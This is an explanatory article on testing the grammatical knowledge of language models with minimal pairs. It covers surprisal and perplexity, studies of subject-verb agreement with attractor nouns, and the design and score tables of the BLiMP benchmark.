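# Testing the grammar of language models with BLiMP, SyntaxGym and other minimal-pair benchmarks

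## Minimal pairs, probability and surprisal

Targeted syntactic evaluation tests how much grammar a language model has learned. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A researcher writes two sentences that differ in one small respect, so that one is grammatical and the other is not, and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" to introduce its benchmark of 67,000 English pairs. SyntaxGym, another well-known collection, has smaller sets of sentences modelled on experiments in the psychology of reading.

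The method depends on the idea that the probability of a string of words is related to whether the string is grammatical, which linguists long had reason to doubt.

### Grammaticality, acceptability and probability

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. It is acceptable if it sounds good to speakers, which also depends on its meaning, its length and how hard it is to process. Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so linguists ask speakers what sounds right and infer the rules from their answers. This usually works, but *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) lists some known mismatches. Sentences with clauses nested two deep, such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped", follow the rules of English but sound bad to speakers. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule, since the verb should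 be "is", but the plural "cabinets" just before the verb makes the mistake easy to miss.

Probability, meaning how likely a string is to occur in speech or writing, is different from grammaticality. In the classic argument for this distinction, Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, and in 1957 it was fair to assume that nobody had ever said either. Yet English speakers read the first aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it easily, while they read the second like a list of unrelated words. Chomsky also considers how "I saw a fragile" might continue. A speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" in that position, but still recognises immediately that only "whale" gives a grammatical sentence. Chomsky had already concluded in the slightly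 earlier *Three Models for the Description of Language* that a string's frequency has no general relation to its grammaticality.

The example has not aged well as an argument against statistics. It assumes that a statistical model must treat all unseen strings alike, in effect giving them probability zero, and that is true only of models that do nothing but count. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, built a very simple model that sorts words into 16 hidden classes. The probability of word $y$ after word $x$ is then a sum over the classes $c$:

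$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c)$$

The model gives some probability to a pair of words that never occur together in the training text, as long as words of the same kinds do. After training on newspaper text, it gave Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. The size of this gap depends heavily on the model. Sprouse and colleagues got a factor of only about 38 from counts of three-word sequences, but their model also gave the grammatical string the higher probability.

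Chomsky's broader point still holds, because a sentence's probability depends on its subject matter as well as its grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a grammatical sentence about a key to the cabinets that is too rusty to fit into its keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more probable, because people often make this agreement error and hardly anyone has needed to describe such a key. Minimal pairs are meant to keep the subject matter constant.

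### What a language model computes

Given the beginning of a text, a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Training consists of predicting the next word over and over in a large body of text. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the procedure: the predictions start out no better than chance, and after each one the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the error would be smaller if the same context came up again. Nobody labels any sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. (Strictly, most current models predict tokens, which may be pieces of words. GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", and the probability of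 the word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.)

The oldest kind of language model, the n-gram model, predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, for instance the last four. Chomsky had pointed out the problem with this in a footnote. In strings of the form "the man who … are here", a verb phrase of any length can fill the gap. So for any fixed number of words, some string of this form is ungrammatical even though every stretch of that length within it could occur in a grammatical sentence. Capturing agreement between a verb and a distant subject requires a model without that limit, and the two main kinds of neural network handle such agreement differently.

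A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, a list of numbers, after each word. Information about the subject has to stay in that memory until the network reaches the verb. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the classic kind of RNN, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in 1997. Its learned "gates" control how much of the old memory stays at each step.

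The transformer, a design from 2017, uses a mechanism called attention instead of a running memory of this sort. For each prediction, it computes a weight for every earlier word and combines information from those words in proportion to their weights. The subject can therefore contribute directly to the prediction of the verb, however many words lie between them. Nearly all modern language models are transformers, but transformers have not always scored higher than recurrent networks on tests of grammar.

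### Surprisal and perplexity

Probabilities of words are small and awkward to compare, so researchers usually convert them to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word after the words before it:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{the words before it})$$

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means half the probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.04 and "is" a probability of 0.01. The surprisals are $-\log_2 0.04 = 4.64$ bits and $-\log_2 0.01 = 6.64$ bits. The difference is 2 bits, so the grammatical verb is $2^2 = 4$ times as probable, and the model passes. The other 95% of the probability goes to other words, such as "were" or "in", but this does not affect the result because the test compares only "are" and "is".

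Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) point to a well-established finding that surprisal predicts how much difficulty people have with each word as they read. This is why tests in the style of psycholinguistics use surprisal.

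Perplexity is the usual overall grade for a language model. For a test text of $N$ words it is

$$\text{PPL} = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

which is the same as 2 raised to the average surprisal per word. Lower is better. An LSTM that Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained on 42 million words of news reached a perplexity of about 57. Its average surprisal was therefore about 5.8 bits, as if it faced a choice among 57 equally likely words at every step.

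Perplexity improves when a model gets better at names, topics, stock phrases or grammar, and it is impossible to tell from the number alone which of these improved. Grammar probably has only a small effect on it, because a sentence may contain a single verb whose form depends on the subject, and a model could get that form wrong without raising its average surprisal much. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between models' perplexity and their scores on grammar tests.

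### Three ways to score a pair

Researchers have compared the members of a pair in three ways, and the choice sometimes changes the result.

| Method | Example pair | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence scoring | "The cats annoy Tim" / "The cats annoys Tim" | The probabilities of the two whole sentences |
| One beginning, two next words | "The cat eats mice" / "The cat eat mice" | The probability of "eats" after "The cat" and of "eat" after "The cat" |
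| Two beginnings, one next word | "The cat eats mice" / "The cats eats mice" | The probability of "eats" after "The cat" and of "eats" after "The cats" |

In all three, the model is right if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability, and its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Guessing would score 50%, but that figure depends on the number of options. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) compares one correct form of a noun with two wrong ones, so guessing would score about 33%.

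Full-sentence scoring works for almost any pair, but the words after the error also affect the result. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that after "The cats" a model wrongly gives "is" a higher probability than "are", 0.03 against 0.02. If "numerous" then has a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.0002 after "is", the products are 0.00002 for the grammatical sentence and 0.000006 for the ungrammatical one. The model passes because "are numerous" is a more common phrase than "is numerous". Longer sentences also tend to score lower, because each additional word multiplies the total by a number below one. BLiMP therefore uses pairs of equal length, and some later studies, including that of Wang and colleagues, divide the log probability by the number of tokens.

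The methods that compare next words avoid the "numerous" problem by stopping at the critical region, the word or phrase where the violation shows. They suit fewer sentences, because the error has to first become visible there. When a method compares two next words after the same beginning, one word may also be more common than the other. Comparing the same next word after two different beginnings removes that difference, and it suits rules where the word that causes the error comes early in the sentence. For example, "ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negative or similar context, so "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The natural test is whether "ever" is more probable after "No students have" than after "Most students have". On the parts of BLiMP that allow a comparison, the three methods gave broadly similar overall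 results but differed on particular constructions.

### Why the method spread

The main alternative in the late 2010s was to train a classifier. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, nearly all with the original author's judgment of whether the sentence is acceptable. They trained neural networks to reproduce the judgments in this collection, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). They had good reason to use single sentences, since linguists usually judge sentences one at a time and the dominant theories of grammar predict that a sentence is either in the language or out of it.

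When a network has been trained on thousands of labelled sentences, a high score may reflect what it learned from the labels, so the score doesn't show how much it had already learned from ordinary text. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues made this objection to CoLA in the BLiMP paper (Alex Warstadt is first author of both). A language model's probability for a sentence can't simply replace the classifier's judgment, because there is no accepted threshold above which a sentence counts as good. Minimal pairs require neither labelled training data nor a threshold. Any model that outputs probabilities can be tested without further training, so an n-gram model and a large transformer can be compared on identical items. People can take the same test by choosing the better sentence of each pair.

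Companies do not always give access to the probabilities of their chat models, so *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark on the meanings of grammatical constructions, asks GPT-5 directly which sentence is more likely. Training a model to follow instructions also shifts its next-word probabilities, which is why Wang and colleagues tested only base models, those trained purely to predict text.

### What a pair has to cancel

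Everything above assumes that grammar is the only reason the two sentences in a well-built pair differ in probability. This is often reasonable. BLiMP's sentences come from templates that a program fills with words, and the results can be silly, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". But both sentences in a pair are equally silly, so this should lower their probabilities by a similar amount.

Minimal-pair comparisons can also mislead. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, consider "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but "he" is a much more common way to begin a sentence than "Cordelia", so a model that gives the second sentence more probability has not necessarily missed the error. The same problem can arise when the sentences differ by a single letter. They found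 that GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, assigned higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The added letter also changes what the sentence is most likely to be about, and people mostly talk about one moon. They argue formally that the comparison is sound to the extent that both strings express the same message.

A single score averaged over many pairs can also hide how models differ and how one model's accuracy varies across grammatical phenomena. On BLiMP, the LSTM averaged 69.8% and a transformer called Transformer-XL averaged 69.6%. But Transformer-XL was about 10 points better than the LSTM on ellipsis (leaving out a repeated word) and 11 points worse on irregular verb forms such as "broken". The LSTM got 91.7% of pairs right where a word like "themselves" has to match an earlier noun, but 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, on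 islands, which are parts of a sentence from which a phrase cannot move to form a question.

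## Subject-verb agreement with distracting nouns

Researchers developed the method using a single rule of English, that a present-tense verb must match its subject in number. When the subject is right next to the verb, a model can get the form right from counts of which words follow which. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is harder because the noun nearest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun an attractor when it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Errors are more common in sentences that contain an attractor. This attractor effect also occurs in people, both when they speak and when they read.

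Agreement interests linguists because the verb's form depends on the structure of the sentence. The shortcut "agree with the most recent noun" works for most sentences, but it fails whenever that noun is an attractor. Sentences with attractors can therefore distinguish a model that has learned something like the real rule from one that relies on the shortcut.

### Four training tasks on Wikipedia sentences

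Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, studied whether an LSTM could learn agreement from ordinary text. They gathered about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. Nobody had to mark the subjects, because the original verb already had the correct form. They trained on about 9% of the sentences and kept 90% for testing, since sentences with several attractors are rare and only a very large test set contains enough of them.

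Their networks were small, with a memory of 50 numbers. They compared four training tasks:

| Training task | What the network sees | What it has to predict | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb | Singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The words before the verb, plus the verb's singular form | Singular or plural | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | A whole sentence; in half of them the verb has the wrong number | Grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
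| Next-word prediction | The words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

The fourth network is an ordinary language model, tested by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the original verb, such as "write" and "writes".

All four error rates are low, but most of the sentences are easy. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network to predict the verb's number from only the common nouns before it. It made errors on 4.2% of the sentences, fewer than the language model, so the sequence of nouns is enough to get most of them right.

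Attractors had a much larger effect. For singular subjects, the full number prediction network made 0.4% errors when no noun came between subject and verb, 0.7% when the last noun in between was also singular, and 6.5% when it was an attractor. With four attractors its error rate reached 17.6%, still far below that of the noun-only network, which got up to 84% of those sentences wrong. Relative clauses also increased errors. Among sentences with one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word like "that", and 25% with one that omitted this word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". The network apparently relied on words like "that" to detect where a clause begins.

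The language model did much worse. It made errors on 32.6% of a sample of sentences with one attractor, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so this means the attractors were pulling its predictions towards the wrong verb.

### Why next-word training did worse

A network trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural gets feedback on exactly what the test measures. The language model has to choose among 10,000 words at every position, and the verb's number matters for only a small part of that task. Its memory holds only 50 values, and most of that space probably goes to other information. Linzen and colleagues expected the language model to score lower for this reason.

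Linzen and colleagues then checked whether a bigger network would close the gap. They used Google's LSTM language model, which had 8,192 units in each of its two layers, was trained on a billion words, and was among the best of its day. Its error rate was still 28.5% on sentences with one attractor, and with four attractors it did worse than a program that always answers "singular". The researchers concluded that predicting the next word does not give a network enough signal to learn agreement, and that it needs more direct teaching.

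Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned much of that verdict two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, using 90 million words of Wikipedia. They tried 68 versions for each language, with different sizes and training settings, and kept the five with the lowest perplexity. On the 2016 test sentences, one of these beat the Google model by a wide margin and came close to the network that had been trained directly on number. They could not say which difference was decisive, but they attributed the improvement to careful tuning. Next-word training can evidently teach a network agreement, and the 2016 networks could have learned more from it.

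There is also some evidence about how next-word models come to make attractor errors. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tested small transformers at many points during training. At first the models gave more probability to whichever verb form is more common overall, which is "is" rather than "are" but "admire" rather than "admires". Next they became sensitive to the word just before the verb. Accuracy on simple plural sentences with "are" rose sharply, while accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor dropped just as sharply. After that, accuracy improved on all kinds of sentence. The average over all sentences rose fairly smoothly, which hid the drop. This order makes sense if a model learns short-range patterns first, because they help with far more of its predictions. A poorly tuned or very small network might then never get much past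 matching the verb to the word before it. That would fit the 2016 results, though nobody has tested the explanation on those networks.

### Nonsense sentences

A model can also choose the right verb without working out the sentence's structure. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other? (2018)* gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", followed by "barks" or "bark". A model that has learned that dogs bark and neighborhoods and parks don't can find the subject from meaning alone.

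Gulordava and colleagues removed this kind of help. They took real sentences in which at least three words separated the two agreeing words, and replaced every content word (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) with a random one of the same type and grammatical form. They kept function words such as "the" and "for". "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model then had to give "finds" more probability than "find". The new sentences keep the structure of the originals but are meaningless, much like Chomsky's "colourless green ideas", so the model can't use plausibility or familiar phrases to find the right form.

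In English, the LSTM scored 81.0% on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense sentences. A model that counts five-word sequences scored 43.4% on the nonsense sentences, so word sequences alone were no help. The LSTM's modest drop suggests that it had learned a good deal about agreement that didn't depend on meaning.

The English result is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 41 original sentences of two types. The small average drop combines a large drop on one type with a gain on the other. On sentences with a clause between subject and verb, which are closest to those of Linzen and colleagues, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonsense versions. On sentences with two joined verbs, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low starting score to ambiguous originals such as "if you have any questions or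 need", where "need" could also be a noun. Their replacement procedure excluded most words with this kind of ambiguity, so the nonsense versions were clearer.

Italian gave a firmer result, with 119 original sentences and a comparison with people. The LSTM scored 92.1% on originals and 85.5% on nonsense, while Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4%. People lose about six points on nonsense as well, so a drop of that size is no sign that a model lacks the rule. (The LSTMs also did better in Hebrew and Russian than in English, and a more recent benchmark extends agreement tests to 101 languages.)

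### Sentences from templates

Sentences with the most demanding structures are rare in real text, and the grammar-analysing programs needed to find them are most likely to make mistakes on those sentences. Marvin and Linzen (2018) instead built sentences from templates in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, which gave the method its name. A template for simple agreement consists of "the", a noun from one list and a verb from another, and a program writes out every combination. They made about 350,000 pairs this way, covering agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and negative polarity items such as "ever". They kept the sentences reasonably plausible, avoiding ones like "the apple laughs".

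They compared the probabilities of whole sentences. They trained their LSTM with the same settings and the same 90 million words of text as Gulordava and colleagues. They also showed both sentences of each pair to people recruited online, who chose the more acceptable one. The table gives most of the results, with the grammatical option first in each example.

| Construction | Example | LSTM | People |
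|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs / laugh | 94% | 96% |
| Agreement in an embedded sentence | The bankers knew the officer smiles / smile | 99% | 93% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 57% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile / smiles | 56% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50% | 85% |
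| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 84% | 78% |
| Simple reflexive | The senators embarrassed themselves / herself | 83% | 96% |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself / themselves | 55% | 87% |
| Simple polarity item | No / Most students have ever lived here | 40% | 98% |

The LSTM did about as well as people when the subject was next to the verb, but performed close to chance when a phrase or clause separated them. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their sentences were harder than those Gulordava and colleagues could find in a fairly small collection of analysed text.

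The LSTM's 50% accuracy on agreement across an object relative clause was an average of high and low scores, not the result of guessing. When the nouns were animate and both were singular ("The author that the minister likes laughs"), it got 83% right. When the main subject was plural and the other noun singular ("The authors that the minister likes laugh"), it got 18%. It favoured singular verbs and verbs that agreed with the nearer noun. People also found this second combination hardest, but still got 77% right.

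The LSTM did badly on the polarity items for a different reason. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities word by word and found that the LSTM typically gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence. But the ungrammatical sentence begins with "Most students", which seems to be a more common opening than "No students", and the difference in probability at the opening outweighed the difference at "ever". The model that counts word sequences got only 6% of these pairs right, which supports this explanation. The 40% score is thus largely a product of full-sentence scoring and is weak evidence about whether the LSTM had learned where "ever" can occur.

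They also trained a second LSTM both to predict the next word and to label each word with a detailed grammatical category, the kind of direct teaching that Linzen and colleagues had recommended. The labelling task raised accuracy across subject relative clauses from 56% to 74% and across prepositional phrases from 57% to 69%, but only from 50% to 57% across object relative clauses. Accuracy still depended heavily on individual words. The second LSTM got every simple reflexive with "himself" or "themselves" right but only 49% of those with "herself", possibly because "herself" is rarer in the training text, or because the network linked it less readily to nouns such as "surgeon".

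### Which verb the tester picks

Accuracy also varied by verb. Marvin and Linzen found that the first LSTM averaged 94% on simple agreement, but it was right every time with "is" and "are" and only 60% of the time with "swims". Their templates used a handful of verbs, so a different set would have produced a different average.

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that the standard test conflates two abilities and measures neither well. The first, which they call systematicity, is the ability to inflect any verb correctly in a given sentence. The second is the ability to correctly inflect the verbs the model would itself produce there. A model could do well on one and badly on the other.

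They proposed a score for each question, using a long list of verbs. Let $c$ be the words of the sentence around the verb, $\mathcal{L}$ the list, $\ell_+$ the correct form of a verb $\ell$, and $\ell_-$ the incorrect form. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the model gives the correct form more probability:

$$\text{EW} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbf{1}\big[P(\ell_+ \mid c) > P(\ell_- \mid c)\big]$$

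The model-weighted score adds up the probability of all the correct forms and divides it by the probability of all the forms, correct and incorrect:

$$\text{MW} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big[P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c)\big]}$$

This is the chance that the model produces a correct form, given that it produces some form of a verb on the list. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the list has three verbs and the sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet":

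| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.300 | is: 0.050 | Yes |
| hang | hang: 0.010 | hangs: 0.020 | No |
| rattle | rattle: 0.001 | rattles: 0.004 | No |

The model inflects one of the three verbs correctly, so its equally weighted score is 0.33. The correct forms have a total probability of 0.311 and all six forms a total of 0.385, so its model-weighted score is 0.311 / 0.385 = 0.81. The model-weighted score is higher because most of the probability is on "are" and very little is on the two verbs the model gets wrong. The model would have scored 1 on a test that used only "be" and 0 on a test that used only "hang".

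Newman and colleagues began with 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single entries in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 depending on the model. They tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and three transformers of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. The sentences came from the templates of Marvin and Linzen and from BLiMP. These are some of the scores for GPT-2 XL:

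| Sentences | Standard test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 97% | 77% | 82% |
| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 91% | 75% | 82% |

On the standard test, GPT-2 XL was nearly perfect on the constructions that the 2018 LSTM failed. Its score was 10 to 20 points lower when the test used a long list of verbs. The third column isn't directly comparable with the other two because it measures a share of probability, while they measure accuracy.

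The errors were concentrated on verbs to which the models assigned low probability, where scores fell by up to 40%. For one version of BERT, on sentences with object relative clauses, sampling from the most probable 60% of predictions would give a correct verb form 97% of the time, compared with 91% when sampling from all predictions. Programs that generate text often exclude the least likely words in this way, so their output has better agreement than the equally weighted score suggests.

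GPT-2 sees only the words before the verb, so some of its apparent errors aren't errors. It may give "experience" a high probability after "The officer" because the sentence could continue as "The officer experience is overwhelming". Newman and colleagues say this is not a problem when a phrase or clause separates subject and verb, and GPT-2 XL still lost between 10 and 20 points on those sentences. Some of the verbs also make odd sentences, but a model that has learned the agreement rule should still get them right, since English speakers can add an "-s" to a verb they have just heard for the first time. The model-weighted score is the more relevant of the two scores for judging the quality of a model's writing.

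More recent work extends the criticism to other words in the sentence. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted pairs from BLiMP and two other collections by how common their content words were in the training text. GPT-2 XL got 96% of the agreement pairs right when the words were common, 90% when they were moderately common and 71% when they were rare. When the model could look up similar passages in a store of training text, its accuracy rose to 83% on rare words and stayed about the same on common ones. So the model needs relevant examples to apply agreement to rare words more often than its unaided score shows.

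### Agreement in newer models

Simple English agreement is now close to solved on BLiMP, the standard test. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers and found that the median transformer scored above 85% in every BLiMP agreement category, making agreement one of the easiest areas of grammar for these models. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports accuracy between 98% and 100% for a model prompted for its judgments on BLiMP's four sets of pairs with regular and irregular plural subjects. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes, mainly from tests with nested clauses, that large models now do better than people on agreement.

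A model can score highly and still show the attractor effect, because a test that only counts right and wrong answers ignores how strongly the model prefers the right verb. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) measured surprisal at the verb in eleven base models, from the original GPT to a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. After a singular subject and a second singular noun, as in "The slogan on the poster", the ungrammatical "were" had about 7.2 bits more surprisal than "was". When the second noun was the plural "posters", the difference shrank to about 4.9 bits. This means the right verb went from roughly 150 times as likely as the wrong one to roughly 30 times.

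Human readers show a similar pattern with these sentences. They read the wrong "were" faster when a plural noun comes before it, which suggests that they find it less jarring. With relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", however, the eleven models differed widely from one another and none reproduced the human pattern. Similar errors in one construction are therefore weak evidence that models and people process agreement in the same way.

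Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested whether models merely memorise which nouns go with which verbs. They taught a new noun and its plural to two models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, which accept images as well as text. The captions were identical for both words, and only the pictures, which had one invented creature or several, showed which word was singular. The training changed only the models' internal representations of the two new words. The models then chose the right verb for these nouns more often than chance with zero to three attractors, although less often than for real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. The models could not have learned these pairings from text, because the words had never appeared next to a verb that showed their number. However, this experiment tested new nouns, whereas Newman and colleagues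 had found their gaps with unlikely verbs.

Some models still struggle with agreement when the distracting noun is in a relative clause. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence? (2026)*, five reference models averaged 92.6% on BLiMP's plain agreement pairs, 90.1% when the distracting noun was in a phrase such as "the sister of the actors", and 73.6% when it was in a relative clause. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck (2026)*, a study of errors that persist through training, attributes the relative-clause errors to neighbouring words, because the verb in the ungrammatical sentence agrees with the noun right beside it, while the verb in the grammatical sentence agrees only with the more distant subject.

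## BLiMP and its 67 kinds of minimal pair

By 2019 several groups had tested grammatical rules other than agreement, but each used its own sentences and scoring method, so it was hard to say whether a model that was good at agreement was also good at, for instance, the placement of "ever". Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to cover much of English grammar in one test. It consists of 67 paradigms, grouped into 12 phenomena, and each paradigm is a set of 1,000 pairs built on one contrast. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 29 of the 42 studies that used a ready-made benchmark used BLiMP. Linguists have also written versions for other languages, and one of the latest is the Romanian *BLiMP-RO* (2026).

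### From templates to pairs

For each paradigm, linguists wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences. A program then fills in words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Each entry is labeled with its grammatical form and the words it can combine with, so the program gives an object only to verbs that take one, unless that is the error the paradigm tests. For "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", the program picks one verb phrase and uses it in both sentences, so only the adverb differs. Earlier template-based sets, including Marvin and Linzen's, had vocabularies of under 200 words.

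The choice of phenomena follows syntax textbooks, but for practical reasons the two sentences of a pair must have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one of them. The entries may appear in a different order.

| Phenomenon | What the pairs test | Paradigms | Example (grammatical option first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Words like "themselves" match their noun | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / herself |
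| Argument structure | Which subjects and objects a verb takes | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark |
| Binding | Where the noun that "himself" refers to can be | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself |
| Control and raising | How words followed by an infinitive differ | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping |
| Determiner-noun agreement | "This" or "these" matches the noun | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs |
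| Ellipsis | When a speaker can leave out a noun | 2 | "Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several", not "one museum and Eva passed several big" |
| Filler-gap dependencies | A moved phrase such as "what" needs an empty position | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find |
| Irregular forms | Past tenses and participles such as "broken" | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle |
| Island effects | Positions a phrase cannot move out of | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? |
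| Negative polarity items | Where "ever" can occur | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over |
| Quantifiers | Where phrases like "at most" can occur | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys |
| Subject-verb agreement | The verb matches its subject | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla |

BLiMP divides determiner-noun agreement, for example, into eight paradigms. The error can be in the noun ("that chairs") or the determiner ("those chair"), the plural can be regular or irregular, and an adjective may or may not come between the determiner and the noun.

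### Why there are two human scores

Warstadt and colleagues had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, check five pairs from each paradigm. Twenty self-described native speakers in the United States judged each pair, for a total of 20 × 5 × 67 = 6,700 judgments. Like the models, they had to choose the better sentence. A paradigm stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and two paradigms failed this test.

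Most of the judges picked the sentence labelled grammatical in 96.4% of the pairs, but individual judgments matched the label only 88.6% of the time. The figures differ because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes. Tang and Qu (2026) measured this effect using the individual judgments in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. One judge agreed with the majority of the remaining judges on 86.9% of pairs, a panel of three on 91.9% and a panel of five on 93.4%.

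But Tang and Qu counted 19 pairs, out of 348 in the released file, where no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. The judges divided evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", for example. If each judge had an 88.6% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 20 judges would almost never be wrong, so carelessness can't explain all of these pairs, and English speakers seem to be split on some of them.

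Models are usually compared with the human score of 88.6%. That is a low standard, because it comes from people who earned about five cents per judgment and were probably working fast. A model that had mastered every rule in BLiMP would score close to 100%, well above "human level".

### Scores in 2020 and since

The table shows the 2020 results for two models and for individual people. The 5-gram model counts sequences of five words in 3.1 billion words of news text. This version of GPT-2 has 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The last column gives the lowest and highest scores of six open base models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 with a slightly different scoring method.

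| Phenomenon | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People | Six newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% | 75–80% |
| Anaphor agreement | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98–99% |
| Argument structure | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 65–73% |
| Binding | 64.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78–81% |
| Control and raising | 68.5% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 74–81% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 70.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% | 91–93% |
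| Ellipsis | 36.9% | 86.6% | 85.0% | 82–89% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% | 67–78% |
| Irregular forms | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% | 90–96% |
| Island effects | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 64–72% |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% | 67–72% |
| Quantifiers | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% | 62–76% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 79–88% |

The 5-gram model scored 61.2%, which suggests that counts of neighbouring words are not enough to do well on BLiMP. GPT-2 scored 7.1 points below people overall. It matched or beat them on anaphor agreement, determiner-noun agreement and ellipsis, and was furthest behind on quantifiers and islands. The LSTM and the older Transformer-XL both scored just under 70%.

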